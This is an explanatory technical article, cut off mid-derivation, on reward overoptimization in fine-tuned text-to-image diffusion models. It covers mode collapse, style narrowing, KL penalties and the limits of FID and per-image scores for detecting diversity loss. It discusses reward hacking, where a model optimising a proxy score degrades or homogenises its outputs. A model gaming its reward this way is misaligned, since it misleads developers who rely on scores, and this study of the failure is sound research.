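# Diversity and distribution-level metrics as signals of reward overoptimization in image generation

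## Reward fine-tuning and what per-image scores leave out

In reward fine-tuning, developers train a working text-to-image generator further so that its images score higher on a separate program, the reward model. The images improve at first, but after a certain point the score keeps rising while the images get worse or more alike. This is reward overoptimization, which many papers call reward hacking. A reward model scores one image at a time, so its scores don't measure how similar the images are to one another. Researchers have therefore turned to measures computed on whole sets of images.

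### The generator as a distribution

Most of the generators discussed here are diffusion models or closely related flow-matching models, both of which turn random noise into an image. In the notation of *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023), sampling begins with an array of pure noise, $x_T$. A neural network removes a little of the noise to give $x_{T-1}$, and repeats this until a clean image $x_0$ remains, often after about fifty steps. A number called the random seed determines the noise, so one prompt can yield many different pictures if the seed is changed.

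Over all seeds, the procedure defines a probability distribution $p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)$, where $c$ is the prompt and $\theta$ denotes the network's weights. For "a dog on a beach", it assigns some probability to images of terriers, some to images with sunsets, and some to images of dogs seen from behind. The base model is the generator before reward fine-tuning, which changes the distribution for every prompt at once. The guidance scale, a sampling setting, also changes the distribution, but without any training. At each step, the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler amplifies the difference between them. A higher scale strengthens the prompt's influence and usually lowers diversity, so a fair comparison of two models must use the same scale for both.

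### Training on a score

A reward model takes an image and its prompt and returns a number, $r(x_0, c)$, meant to predict human preference. PickScore and HPSv2 are versions of CLIP, a network that matches images with text, fine-tuned on records of which images people preferred. ImageReward is similar but builds on BLIP, another image-text network. The LAION aesthetic predictor doesn't use the prompt. It is a linear model on CLIP features, fitted to 176,000 human ratings. Some rewards are rule-based, such as GenEval, which uses an object detector to check whether an image contains the right objects in the right number, colour and position.

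Whatever the reward, the aim of training is to raise its average:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{x_0 \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}\left[\,r(x_0, c)\,\right].$$

The main methods differ in how they turn scores into weight updates. DDPO (Black and colleagues) treats each denoising step as a decision and uses a policy gradient to raise the probability of the steps that led to high-scoring images. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends this to flow-matching models by adding randomness to a sampler that otherwise has none after the seed, and it scores each image relative to others made from the same prompt. DRaFT, introduced in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023), instead differentiates back through the sampling steps to compute how the reward would change with each weight. ReFL, an earlier method, also uses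 the reward's gradient, but takes it from a one-step prediction of the finished image, made at a random point late in sampling. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses reward to divide generated images into positive and negative examples, then steers the model toward the positive ones with an ordinary diffusion training loss.

All of these methods evaluate an image only by its score. Flow-GRPO comes closest to evaluating images as a set, because it generates a group of images for each prompt. But it compares only their scores, subtracting the group's mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation. A group of near-copies therefore gets the same normalized scores as a group of varied images with the same raw scores.

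### Overoptimization

A reward model only roughly approximates human judgment. To measure how well reward models do this, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, generated 50 images for each of 550 prompts and had three annotators judge whether each image matched its prompt. They then computed how often a reward model ranks a matching image above a non-matching one, where chance would give 0.5. On a mixed set of prompts, ImageReward scored 0.76, PickScore 0.75 and plain CLIP 0.67. On prompts that specify a number of objects, ImageReward fell to 0.66. The paper's main observation is that fine-tuning goes wrong most clearly when the reward matches human judgment poorly. This does not depend on the exact figures, which come from older reward models.

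Overoptimization, then, means training past the point where a rising reward still reflects better images by human judgment. A held-out score, meaning a per-image score that played no part in training, is the usual automatic check. There is also a formal version. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, write $\tilde R$ for the reward used in training and $R$ for the true one, and call $\tilde R$ hackable if some model that maximises it earns less true reward than the base model did:

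$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R) \quad \text{for some } \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \tilde R).$$

Here $\pi$ is the fine-tuned model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model. In this definition, the true reward is also an average over individual samples, so taken literally, a model that answers every request for a dog with the same excellent photograph does not count as reward hacking. To count that as a failure, the true reward would have to reflect how people judge several images together.

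### Three failures under one name

Papers on reward hacking tend to list its symptoms together. *PAST* (2026) lists structural distortions, loss of detail and uniform patterns. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) groups mode collapse with repetitive structures and over-amplified local patterns. These lists cover at least three different problems, which need different measurements.

Reward fine-tuning can make individual images worse. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, which generates images token by token instead of by denoising, on several rewards in turn. Under every reward, they found warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. Reward models are bad at penalising these artifacts. On 202 pairs of images, one with such artifacts and one without, HPS scored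 the clean image higher in 108 pairs and the aesthetic predictor in only 84, which is worse than chance.

In mode collapse, different seeds for one prompt yield nearly the same image. Each image may be excellent, but within-prompt diversity, or how much images from the same prompt differ, falls toward zero.

In style narrowing, images for different prompts drift toward the same look, face, layout or tone, which lowers across-prompt diversity. Hong and colleagues describe such a drift for each reward they tried. Training on HPS gave vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colour, while training on an object detector or a model that checks prompt content gave simple scenes with the object in the middle.

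Mode collapse and style narrowing can occur separately. A model could draw the same castle and the same teapot every time, each in its own style, or it could draw a hundred different castles and a hundred different teapots, all in the same orange dusk. The literature does not always distinguish the two. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) separates semantic collapse, where images lose their connection to the prompt, from diversity collapse, and illustrates both with four successive checkpoints of one DRaFT run. As the aesthetic score rises, the pictures dissolve into abstract textures and their backgrounds converge. This distinction is useful, but "diversity collapse" still covers both sameness within a prompt and sameness across prompts. Clark and colleagues trained on 45 animal names and reported an eventual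 collapse to "very similar high-reward images", which could also describe either kind of sameness.

### Two models with the same mean reward

A score cannot separate these cases. In an invented example, two models each make four images for the prompt "a dog on a beach", and a reward model scores them.

| Seed | Model A | Score | Model B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | terrier running, sunset | 8.0 | terrier running, sunset | 8.0 |
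| 2 | the same image | 8.0 | sheepdog asleep, noon | 7.7 |
| 3 | the same image | 8.0 | puppy digging, fog | 8.3 |
| 4 | the same image | 8.0 | greyhound in the surf | 8.0 |
| Mean | | 8.0 | | 8.0 |

The two models have the same mean reward, but a user who asked for four options would not consider them equally good. If Model A repeated the digging puppy instead, its mean would rise to 8.3 and exceed Model B's, so optimising mean reward with no other constraint favours concentrating on one picture.

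*Flow-GRPO* (Liu et al.) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore twice, once with a KL penalty and once without. The penalty uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, to discourage the model from moving away from the base model. The two runs ended with nearly the same PickScore on the test prompts, 23.41 without the penalty and 23.31 with it. Without the penalty, though, the outputs converged on a single style, and different seeds gave nearly identical pictures.

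| Held-out score | Base model | Trained without KL penalty (collapsed) | Trained with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic | 5.39 | 6.15 | 5.92 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 4.07 | 4.16 | 4.22 |
| ImageReward | 0.87 | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.33 | 3.57 | 3.66 |

All four scores are higher for the collapsed model than for the base model. Three are slightly lower than in the run with the penalty, but a developer who had only the collapsed run would see every score improve.

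### Why more held-out scores do not help

Liu and colleagues report that dropping the KL penalty in the PickScore run did not affect image quality. They think this is probably because PickScore overlaps with the scores they used to measure quality. That is plausible, since several popular scores start from the same CLIP features and learn from similar human ratings. It suggests measuring quality with more scores, and more varied ones.

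Additional per-image scores help when individual images are bad. When the same team trained on GenEval without a KL penalty, the held-out DeQA score fell from 4.07 to 2.77 and the held-out ImageReward score fell from 0.87 to 0.44, revealing the damage. Hong and colleagues built a score specifically for artifacts, using about 200 example images. It identified the clean image in 161 of the 202 pairs, and adding it to HPS training raised a benchmark's realism score from 0.45 to 0.58.

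Averages of extra held-out scores cannot rule out a loss of diversity, however good and independent the scores are. With $K$ scores, each image is a point with $K$ coordinates, and a model's average scores are a weighted average of its images' points. By Carathéodory's theorem, a standard result about convex sets, some weighted mixture of at most $K+1$ of those images has exactly the same averages. With five held-out scores, a model that generates only six different images for a prompt can therefore match every average of a model that generates millions.

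Reporting the spread of the scores along with their mean helps a little, because identical images must have identical scores. But different images can also have the same score. Model B's terrier and greyhound both scored 8.0, so the scores alone can't show whether the model drew two different dogs or the same dog twice.

A per-image score sometimes falls along with diversity. In a GenEval run by He and colleagues, also without a KL penalty, the preference score HPSv3 fell from 9.70 to 6.73 while a measure of within-prompt diversity fell from 21.84 to 15.6. But the drop in HPSv3 reflects worse individual images, which happened to coincide with the loss of diversity. In the PickScore run above, diversity fell without that drop.

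### Comparing images as a set

Measuring how alike a group of images is requires a way to measure the difference between any two of them. Researchers use a feature encoder, a trained network that turns an image into a vector, and treat the distance between vectors as the visual difference between images. Comparing pixels works poorly because shifting a photograph slightly to the left changes most of its pixel values, though a viewer would hardly notice. He and colleagues use an encoder called DINOv3 and average the distance between all pairs of images in a group. A reward score is a single number, while an encoder's vector typically contains hundreds, so the vectors can differ between a terrier and a greyhound even if the scores don't. The choice of encoder affects which differences are measured. An encoder that responds mainly to objects will place an oil painting of a dog close to a photograph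 of the same dog, so it will be poor at detecting a loss of variety in style.

Some measures also compare a model's output with a reference set, which may be real photographs or the base model's own images for the same prompts. Either choice can lead to reference mismatch, a difference from the reference set that fine-tuning was meant to produce. Clark and colleagues observed that training on HPSv2 generally makes images more colourful and less photorealistic. Such a model moves away from a reference set of photographs even if every user prefers the new look. Any deliberate improvement in style also increases the measured distance from the base model's images.

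There are four main families of set-level measure.

| Family | What it compares | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distances | set with set: the centre and spread of two clouds of feature vectors | real or base-model images |
| Precision and recall | set with set: how much of each set lies close to the other | real or base-model images |
| Pairwise perceptual diversity, including the Vendi score | images within one set | none |
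| Distance from the base model, including KL divergence | the fine-tuned model's distribution with the base model's | the base model |

Diversity measures computed within a set of images avoid reference mismatch, but they don't account for quality, so four images ruined in four different ways count as diverse. To guard against this when they built diversity into training, He et al. gave extra credit for variety only to images that already scored above their group's average.

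The choice of image set affects what a diversity metric measures as much as the formula does. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) works with diversity within a group of images, which is within-prompt diversity if the images share a prompt. A set with one image for each of a thousand prompts has no two images from the same prompt, so a pairwise diversity score computed on it does not directly measure mode collapse. The score can be high simply because the prompts ask for different subjects, such as castles and teapots.

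A diversity figure also means little without the corresponding reward, since a model that has barely trained keeps nearly all of the base model's variety. Kang and colleagues therefore repeat their training with KL penalties of different strengths and plot diversity against reward. The curve of the best diversity reached at each level of reward is the reward–diversity frontier, and one method beats another if its frontier lies higher. When any of these measures is used as a warning, its lead time also matters. Lead time is the number of training steps between the metric's alarm and the first degradation that human raters detect, and it is negative if the raters notice first.

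## Why maximising a reward narrows the range of images

In the dog example above, a model that always drew the digging puppy earned a higher mean reward than one that drew four different dogs. No other mixture of the four can match it, because a model's mean reward is the average of its images' scores, weighted by how often it draws each one, and any probability left on a lower-scoring dog pulls that average down. The same argument holds for any number of images.

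### Maximising reward alone

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, state the general version as a lemma. For a given prompt $c$, the distribution with the highest expected reward is

$$p^*(x_0 \mid c) = \delta(x_0 - x_0^*), \qquad x_0^* = \arg\max_{x_0} r(x_0, c),$$

where $\delta$, the Dirac delta, puts all probability on a single point. The proof uses a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ to enforce the rule that probabilities sum to one, which turns the objective into $\int p(x)\,[r(x) - \lambda]\,dx + \lambda$. Where $r(x)$ is below $\lambda$, the best choice is $p(x) = 0$. If $r(x)$ were above $\lambda$ anywhere, the integral could grow without limit. So $\lambda$ must equal the highest reward, and only images that reach it keep any probability. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties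 is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, had already made the same point about language models.

The lemma applies to each prompt separately, so it predicts mode collapse but not style narrowing, since every prompt could have its own best picture. It does predict style narrowing when the reward ignores the prompt, as the LAION aesthetic predictor does, because the same image then scores highest for every prompt. In *PRDP* (2024), a model trained with DDPO on 45 animal names, using this predictor and no KL penalty, ended up generating similar images for all of them.

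### Adding a KL penalty

The usual remedy is the KL penalty. With it, the objective for one prompt becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)}\right],$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the optimum. It again adds a multiplier $\lambda$ for the sum of the probabilities, then sets the derivative with respect to each $p(x)$ to zero:

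$$r(x) - \beta\left(\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $p(x)$ and restoring the prompt gives

$$p^*(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\;p_{\text{base}}(x \mid c)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,c)}{\beta}\right).$$

The optimum is the base distribution multiplied by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ and divided by $Z(c)$ so that it sums to one. Some methods that look quite different have the same target. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that DiffusionNFT aims at this solution too, although its derivation is different.

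The constant $Z(c)$ cancels when one compares two images $a$ and $b$ for the same prompt:

$$\frac{p^*(a)}{p^*(b)} = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(a)}{p_{\text{base}}(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}\right).$$

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) conclude from this ratio that small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, and that images with equal rewards keep the proportions they had in the base model. To see both effects in the four dogs, suppose the base model draws each a quarter of the time.

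| Image | Score | Base model | Optimum, $\beta = 1$ | Optimum, $\beta = 0.1$ | Optimum, $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| terrier running | 8.0 | 25% | 24.4% | 4.5% | about $10^{-11}$% |
| sheepdog asleep | 7.7 | 25% | 18.1% | 0.2% | about $10^{-24}$% |
| puppy digging | 8.3 | 25% | 33.0% | 90.7% | almost 100% |
| greyhound in the surf | 8.0 | 25% | 24.4% | 4.5% | about $10^{-11}$% |

As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum approaches the single image of the collapse lemma. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a paper on language models, argues that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because every option the base model could produce keeps some probability. The terrier in the last column also keeps some probability, but so little that no user would ever see it.

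The effective penalty can also be weaker than the nominal $\beta$. Some methods measure the distance from a reference that they periodically update towards the current model, and Zhu and colleagues warn that the model can then drift further with each update. If each round reaches its optimum and that optimum becomes the next reference, $n$ rounds multiply the base distribution by $\exp(n\,r/\beta)$, the same as a single round with a penalty of $\beta/n$.

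### Two rewards, one of which narrows

Tilting a distribution in this way doesn't always make it narrower. Suppose we represent each image by a single number $x$, such as its colour saturation. Let $x$ follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 under the base model, and let $\beta = 1$.

With the reward $r(x) = x$, more saturation is always better. The optimum is proportional to

$$e^{-x^2/2}\, e^{x} \;\propto\; e^{-(x-1)^2/2},$$

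a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. With the reward $r(x) = -(x-2)^2/2$, the ideal saturation is 2 and the score falls on either side of it. The optimum is now proportional to

$$e^{-x^2/2}\, e^{-(x-2)^2/2} \;\propto\; e^{-(x-1)^2},$$

which has mean 1 and variance 1/2. Both rewards shift the model by the same amount, but only the second narrows it. (The Fréchet distance from the base model hardly separates them, at 1 and about 1.09.)

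The results differ because a reward with a constant slope shifts the whole distribution, while a reward with a peak also pulls the two sides together. With the penalty weakened to $\beta = 0.1$, the first model moves to a mean of 10 and keeps its variance of 1, while the second moves to a mean of 1.82 and its variance drops to 0.09. The collapse lemma doesn't apply to the first reward because it has no maximum. Real pixel values have limits, so a real reward does have a highest value, but it may still rise at a roughly constant rate around a model far from that value.

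A fall in diversity does not prove overoptimization. Suppose people like a saturation of 2 best and dislike departures from it exactly as much as the second reward's formula implies. Fine-tuning on that reward halves the variance, but it also raises the mean true reward from −2.5 to −0.75. Similarly, if a base model gives a third of its dogs five legs, removing those dogs reduces the variety of its output, but users will prefer the result. Stable diversity does not rule out overoptimization either. If people dislike strong colours, the first reward makes every image worse without changing the variance.

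### Images that drop out of training

The formulas above describe where training would end if it found the optimum exactly. In practice, the way training collects its data can narrow the model further. DDPO and Flow-GRPO are on-policy methods, which means that they learn from images the model itself has generated during training. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* writes the gradient for the penalised objective as

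$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\left(r(x) - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)}\right)\right].$$

The term with $\beta$ counteracts the reward. If an image is rarer than in the base model, the logarithm is negative and the term raises the image's probability. But the average includes only images that the current model produces.

Suppose 10% of the base model's images for a prompt showed a sleeping dog, and training has cut this to 0.01%. An image of a sleeping dog would now receive a large correction of about $6.9\beta$, since the natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9. But with 24 images per update for this prompt, a sleeping dog appears in only about one update in 400. Even the exact gradient weights the correction by the image's probability, which leaves about $0.0007\beta$. The optimum still includes sleeping dogs, but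 training has almost no signal to bring them back.

One fix is to reverse the KL divergence and compute $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{base}} \,\|\, p_\theta)$, which becomes large when the model stops producing something that the base model often produced. As *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains, this version requires samples from the base model, so images that the model no longer produces still count. DDRL, a method for image models described in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), does something similar with a fixed dataset in place of the base model. However, GX-Chen and colleagues show that the reversed penalty doesn't guarantee diversity, because its optimum, though different, can also be concentrated on one kind of output.

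### Is collapse unavoidable?

Clark and colleagues, who introduced DRaFT, took reward hacking as a sign of deficiencies in existing rewards. They tried to prevent it by randomly disabling parts of the reward model as it scored images, a technique called dropout, but the image model collapsed even at dropout rates above 95%. Jena and colleagues explain that a reward model with dropout, averaged over the random choices, is still a fixed reward function with its own top-scoring image. They conclude from this and the lemma that reward hacking is "an unavoidable artifact" of maximising expected reward, not a defect of the reward.

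The lemma supports part of this conclusion. It shows that maximising any reward computed one image at a time, however accurate, favours a single image (or a set of tied images) when nothing else constrains the model. But it doesn't establish whether that image is good. If the highest-scoring image is a dog with five legs, the reward is flawed, and a better one would score a different image highest. Jena and colleagues use "reward hacking" mainly for the loss of diversity, so their claim is best read as a claim about mode collapse.

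Even for mode collapse, the lemma assumes a model that can represent any distribution. A real network has limited flexibility and shares its weights across all prompts, but these limits do little to prevent collapse in practice. Jena and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and still got severe mode collapse. For the prompt "An astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, cinematic, dramatic", six seeds gave six images with almost the same pose and background.

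Limited model flexibility can make the problem worse. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on toy language models that choose each token by looking only at the previous one. With a weak penalty ($\beta = 0.02$), 99.6% of the outputs were valid, but the models ended at a distance of 0.70 from the intended distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1. Models of the same kind could have come within 0.36. The result held across eight base models, but the figures may not carry over to image generators.

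The lemma also assumes that there is no penalty and that training reaches the optimum, whereas developers usually stop earlier. In the simplest idealised dynamics, the log of the probability ratio between two images changes at a rate equal to their difference in reward. After training for a time $t$, the model is the base distribution multiplied by $\exp(t\,r)$ and renormalised, which is exactly the optimum for a KL penalty with $\beta = 1/t$. Stopping early therefore acts like a KL penalty that weakens the longer training runs. The degree of collapse depends on when training stops as well as on the optimum it approaches.

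The lemma's remaining assumption is that only one image has the highest reward. If several images tie, any mixture of them is optimal. Ties are rare with a score like PickScore but common with a rule-based reward like GenEval, where many different images can pass every check. Even when images tie, training tends to favour some over others. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves this for a simple model that chooses among several equally good options and one bad one. With no KL penalty and small enough steps, both GRPO and REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, end up putting all the probability on a single option. An option that gains a little probability by chance is sampled more often, so training reinforces it more often. With a KL penalty, the optimum would instead keep the tied options in the base model's proportions.

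### How much the optimiser matters

*A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that two optimisers can reach the same reward but lose different amounts of diversity, and so that the objective alone doesn't determine the loss. The paper compares PPO, as used in DDPO, with LOOP, a variant it introduces. For each prompt, LOOP generates $K$ images and subtracts from each image's reward the average reward of the other $K - 1$. PPO generates one image at a time and subtracts a running average from earlier updates. Both limit the size of each update, and neither has a KL penalty.

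On the aesthetic task, LOOP with $K = 4$ scored 7.71 on held-out prompts, against 6.68 for PPO. Gupta and colleagues also measured diversity as the average distance between CLIP vectors within a batch of images, for four animals (hippopotamus, octopus, snail and cheetah). PPO had the lowest diversity for all four, so LOOP with $K = 4$ beat it on both reward and diversity. They suggest that comparing several images from the same prompt reinforces every image that beats the average, whereas PPO tends to amplify one dominant kind.

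This result is surprising because the model with the higher reward would normally be the less varied one. However, it covers only four prompts and one reward, and it compares the optimisers with each other, so it doesn't show how much of the base model's variety LOOP preserved. *iADD* (2026) uses a cleaner design, comparing the diversity of different optimisers at one fixed level of reward. The choice of optimiser mattered there too, and the paper's own method, which has no KL penalty, did better than a method with one.

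Another apparent counterexample is weaker than it looks because the model was trained directly for the kind of diversity being measured. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024) trained Stable Diffusion 2 on millions of prompts and reported that its images became more diverse, meaning that skin tones in pictures of people were more balanced. For each prompt, the model made 16 images, a classifier sorted them into four skin tones, and the reward fell as the proportions moved away from an even split. The measure of imbalance runs from 0 for an even split to 0.87 when everyone has the same skin tone.

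| Model | ImageReward | Skin-tone imbalance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.273 | 0.567 |
| Trained on ImageReward only | 0.783 | 0.659 |
| Trained on skin-tone balance only | 0.093 | 0.479 |
| Trained on both, plus object composition | 0.701 | 0.499 |

Training on ImageReward alone made the imbalance worse, as expected with a per-image reward. The imbalance shrank only when the reward was computed over a whole group of images, a kind of reward the collapse lemma doesn't cover. The experiment is therefore evidence about the objective rather than the optimiser.

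### Diversity loss in the early denoising steps

A diffusion model determines different features of an image at different points in sampling. At the start, the noise is so strong that partly denoised versions of very different pictures overlap, so almost any picture is still possible. As the noise shrinks, these versions separate, and the remaining steps mostly fill in detail. Fine-tuning that changes the early steps can therefore remove whole kinds of image.

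Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024), in *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, tested which sampling steps cause most of the change in a fine-tuned model's images. They used DDPO to fine-tune a model that generates faces without prompts in 40 steps. They then started each image with the fine-tuned model and switched to the base model partway through. For all three rewards they tried, most of the change came from the early, noisy steps. Even when the base model took over as early as the midpoint, the finished image stayed close to the fine-tuned model's.

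Their remedy, HRF, skips the noisiest steps in training. It adds noise to a finished image up to an intermediate step and trains the model only from there on, so the overall structure of the face is already in place. A second version, HRF-D, chooses the starting step automatically. The table shows their results for the aesthetic reward. The Vendi score is roughly the number of distinct kinds of image in a set.

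| Model | Aesthetic score | Vendi score (CLIP features) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.11 | 10.34 |
| DDPO | 5.55 | 4.55 |
| HRF | 5.18 | 9.89 |
| HRF-D | 5.41 | 9.59 |

HRF kept nearly all of the diversity, but it achieved only about a sixth of DDPO's gain in reward, so it may have kept the diversity only because it changed the model less. HRF-D is better evidence because it achieved about two thirds of the gain and kept 93% of the base model's Vendi score. However, a fair comparison would need DDPO's diversity at a matching aesthetic score of 5.41, which the paper doesn't report.

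Barceló and colleagues also used DDPO with rewards based on compressed file size. Rewarding small files raised the Vendi score from 10.34 to 13.04, while rewarding large files lowered it to 8.63. The optimiser was the same in both cases, so the direction of the change depended on the reward, much as it did with the two normal distributions. Barceló and colleagues don't count the rise as a success, because variety can also increase when images stop resembling the base model's output.

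Jena and colleagues also conclude that the early sampling steps determine which kinds of image a model can produce. Their method, Annealed Importance Guidance, therefore relies on the base model at the start of sampling and gradually switches to the fine-tuned one. But their experiments show that training only on late steps doesn't prevent a loss of variety. The version of DRaFT they used computes its gradient through the last step alone, and it still lost variety in pose and background, which the model determines much earlier. This is probably because one network performs every step, so an update meant for the last step changes the first ones too.

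## Fréchet Inception Distance and its variants

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is one of the most popular ways to compare two sets of images. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* to evaluate GANs, an older type of image generator that was also prone to mode collapse.

### Calculating FID

The calculation starts with a feature encoder, Inception-v3, which its developers trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. For each image in the two sets, the layer just before classification gives a vector of 2,048 numbers. The next step is to compute the mean vector $m$ and the covariance matrix $C$ of each set. The mean is the centre of the cloud of vectors, and the covariance describes its spread in every direction. FID combines them as follows:

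$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m_g - m_r\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C_g + C_r - 2\,(C_g C_r)^{1/2}\right),$$

where $r$ stands for the reference set, $g$ for the generated set, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower values mean that the sets are closer, and FID is zero when both the means and the covariances match.

The formula is a special case of a more general distance, found by pairing the points of two clouds so that the average squared distance between partners is as small as possible. Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) explain in *Rethinking FID* that this distance is difficult to compute in general but reduces to the formula above when both clouds are Gaussian. Heusel and colleagues used only the mean and covariance for practical reasons. They chose the Gaussian because it has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, so it adds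 the fewest further assumptions.

Heusel et al. tested FID by damaging photographs of faces with noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls or stray black and white pixels, or by mixing in unrelated ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily with the amount of damage in all six tests. But none of the tests replaced varied faces with similar ones, so they provide little evidence of how FID responds to mode collapse.

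### Shift and spread

The first term of the formula measures how far the average features have moved, and the second measures the difference in spread. If each image is a single number, as with the colour saturation in the previous section, FID becomes

$$(\text{difference in means})^2 + (\text{difference in standard deviations})^2.$$

In that example, one reward moved the mean from 0 to 1 and left the variance at 1, so the distance from the base model is 1.00. The other reward moved the mean by the same amount but also halved the variance, which lowered the standard deviation from 1 to about 0.71. The change in standard deviation adds $(1 - 0.71)^2$, or about 0.09, to the distance, for a total of 1.09. Losing half the variance therefore accounts for only about 8% of the distance.

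With the weaker penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, FID is even more misleading. It is 100 for the first model, which has moved far but kept all its variance, and only about 3.8 for the second, which has lost 91% of its variance.

The same arithmetic applies to real features. If fine-tuning multiplies every standard deviation by $c$ without changing the directions of spread, the second term equals $(1-c)^2$ times the reference set's total variance. A complete collapse adds 100% of that variance, but a 10% decrease in standard deviation adds only 1%. A 10% increase also adds 1%, so we can't tell from the spread term alone whether diversity has fallen or risen. Reporting the two terms separately, along with each set's total variance, would remove much of this ambiguity with almost no extra work.

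### The choice of reference set

If the reference set contains real photographs, FID can fall or rise during fine-tuning, depending on where the photographs lie relative to the base model's images. The table shows this for the two saturation models, with two invented sets of photographs.

| Reference set | Base model | Shifted model | Shifted and narrowed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model images (mean 0, variance 1) | 0 | 1 | 1.09 |
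| Vivid photographs (mean 1, variance 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Muted photographs (mean −1, variance 1) | 1 | 4 | 4.09 |

Both fine-tuned models, including the one that lost half its variance, look like large improvements when compared with the vivid photographs, but they look much worse when compared with the muted ones.

If the reference set is the base model's own output, FID starts at zero and any change raises it. Jena and colleagues use this version, generating 50 images for each of 40 prompts with both the base model and the fine-tuned one, from the same seeds. Using the base model's output as the reference avoids an arbitrary choice of photographs, but it doesn't avoid reference mismatch.

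Many evaluations on COCO, a dataset of captioned everyday photographs, generate only one image per caption, so they can't reveal mode collapse within a caption. If a model picked one random base-model image for each caption and returned it for every seed, its FID in such an evaluation would be the same as the base model's.

Using several seeds per prompt helps, but differences between prompts can still hide mode collapse within each prompt. If 80% of the total variance lies between prompts and 20% within them, complete collapse raises FID by about 1% to 20% of the total variance. The low figure applies when images vary in the same directions within prompts as between them, and the high figure applies when the directions are entirely separate. Computing FID separately for each prompt would solve this, but would require very many images per prompt.

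### Sample-size bias

FID estimates from a finite number of images are too high on average. Errors in the estimated means and covariances don't cancel, because the formula squares differences. For example, two samples from the same model have slightly different means, so the squared distance between those means is positive.

Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, show that with $N$ generated images the expected value is approximately

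$$\mathrm{FID}_N \approx \mathrm{FID}_\infty + \frac{K}{N},$$

where $K$ depends on the generator. Using the same $N$ for every model therefore doesn't make a comparison fair. They trained two GANs with identical architectures and found that the first had the better FID at one sample size and the second at another. Their remedy is to compute FID at several sample sizes, fit a straight line against $1/N$ and extend it to $1/N = 0$.

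The bias in FID shrinks slowly as the number of images grows. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) reports an FID of about 8.1 with 10,000 images in a test where the value should approach zero. The paper also notes that FID has no unbiased estimator and proposes the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which has one.

For reward fine-tuning, the more serious problem is that the bias can favour a model that has lost diversity. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) compared two separate sets of 2,500 real images. Pulling the features of one set 10% closer to their mean lowered FID from 19.50 to 19.43, so the narrower set scored slightly better.

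The formula explains why. Let $V$ be the total variance of the real features and let $S$ be the trace of $(C_g C_r)^{1/2}$ before any contraction. Sampling noise keeps the two estimated covariances from lining up perfectly, so $S$ is smaller than $V$. If the generated features contract by a factor $c$, then, leaving aside the small error in the means,

$$\mathrm{FID}(c) \approx V(1 + c^2) - 2cS,$$

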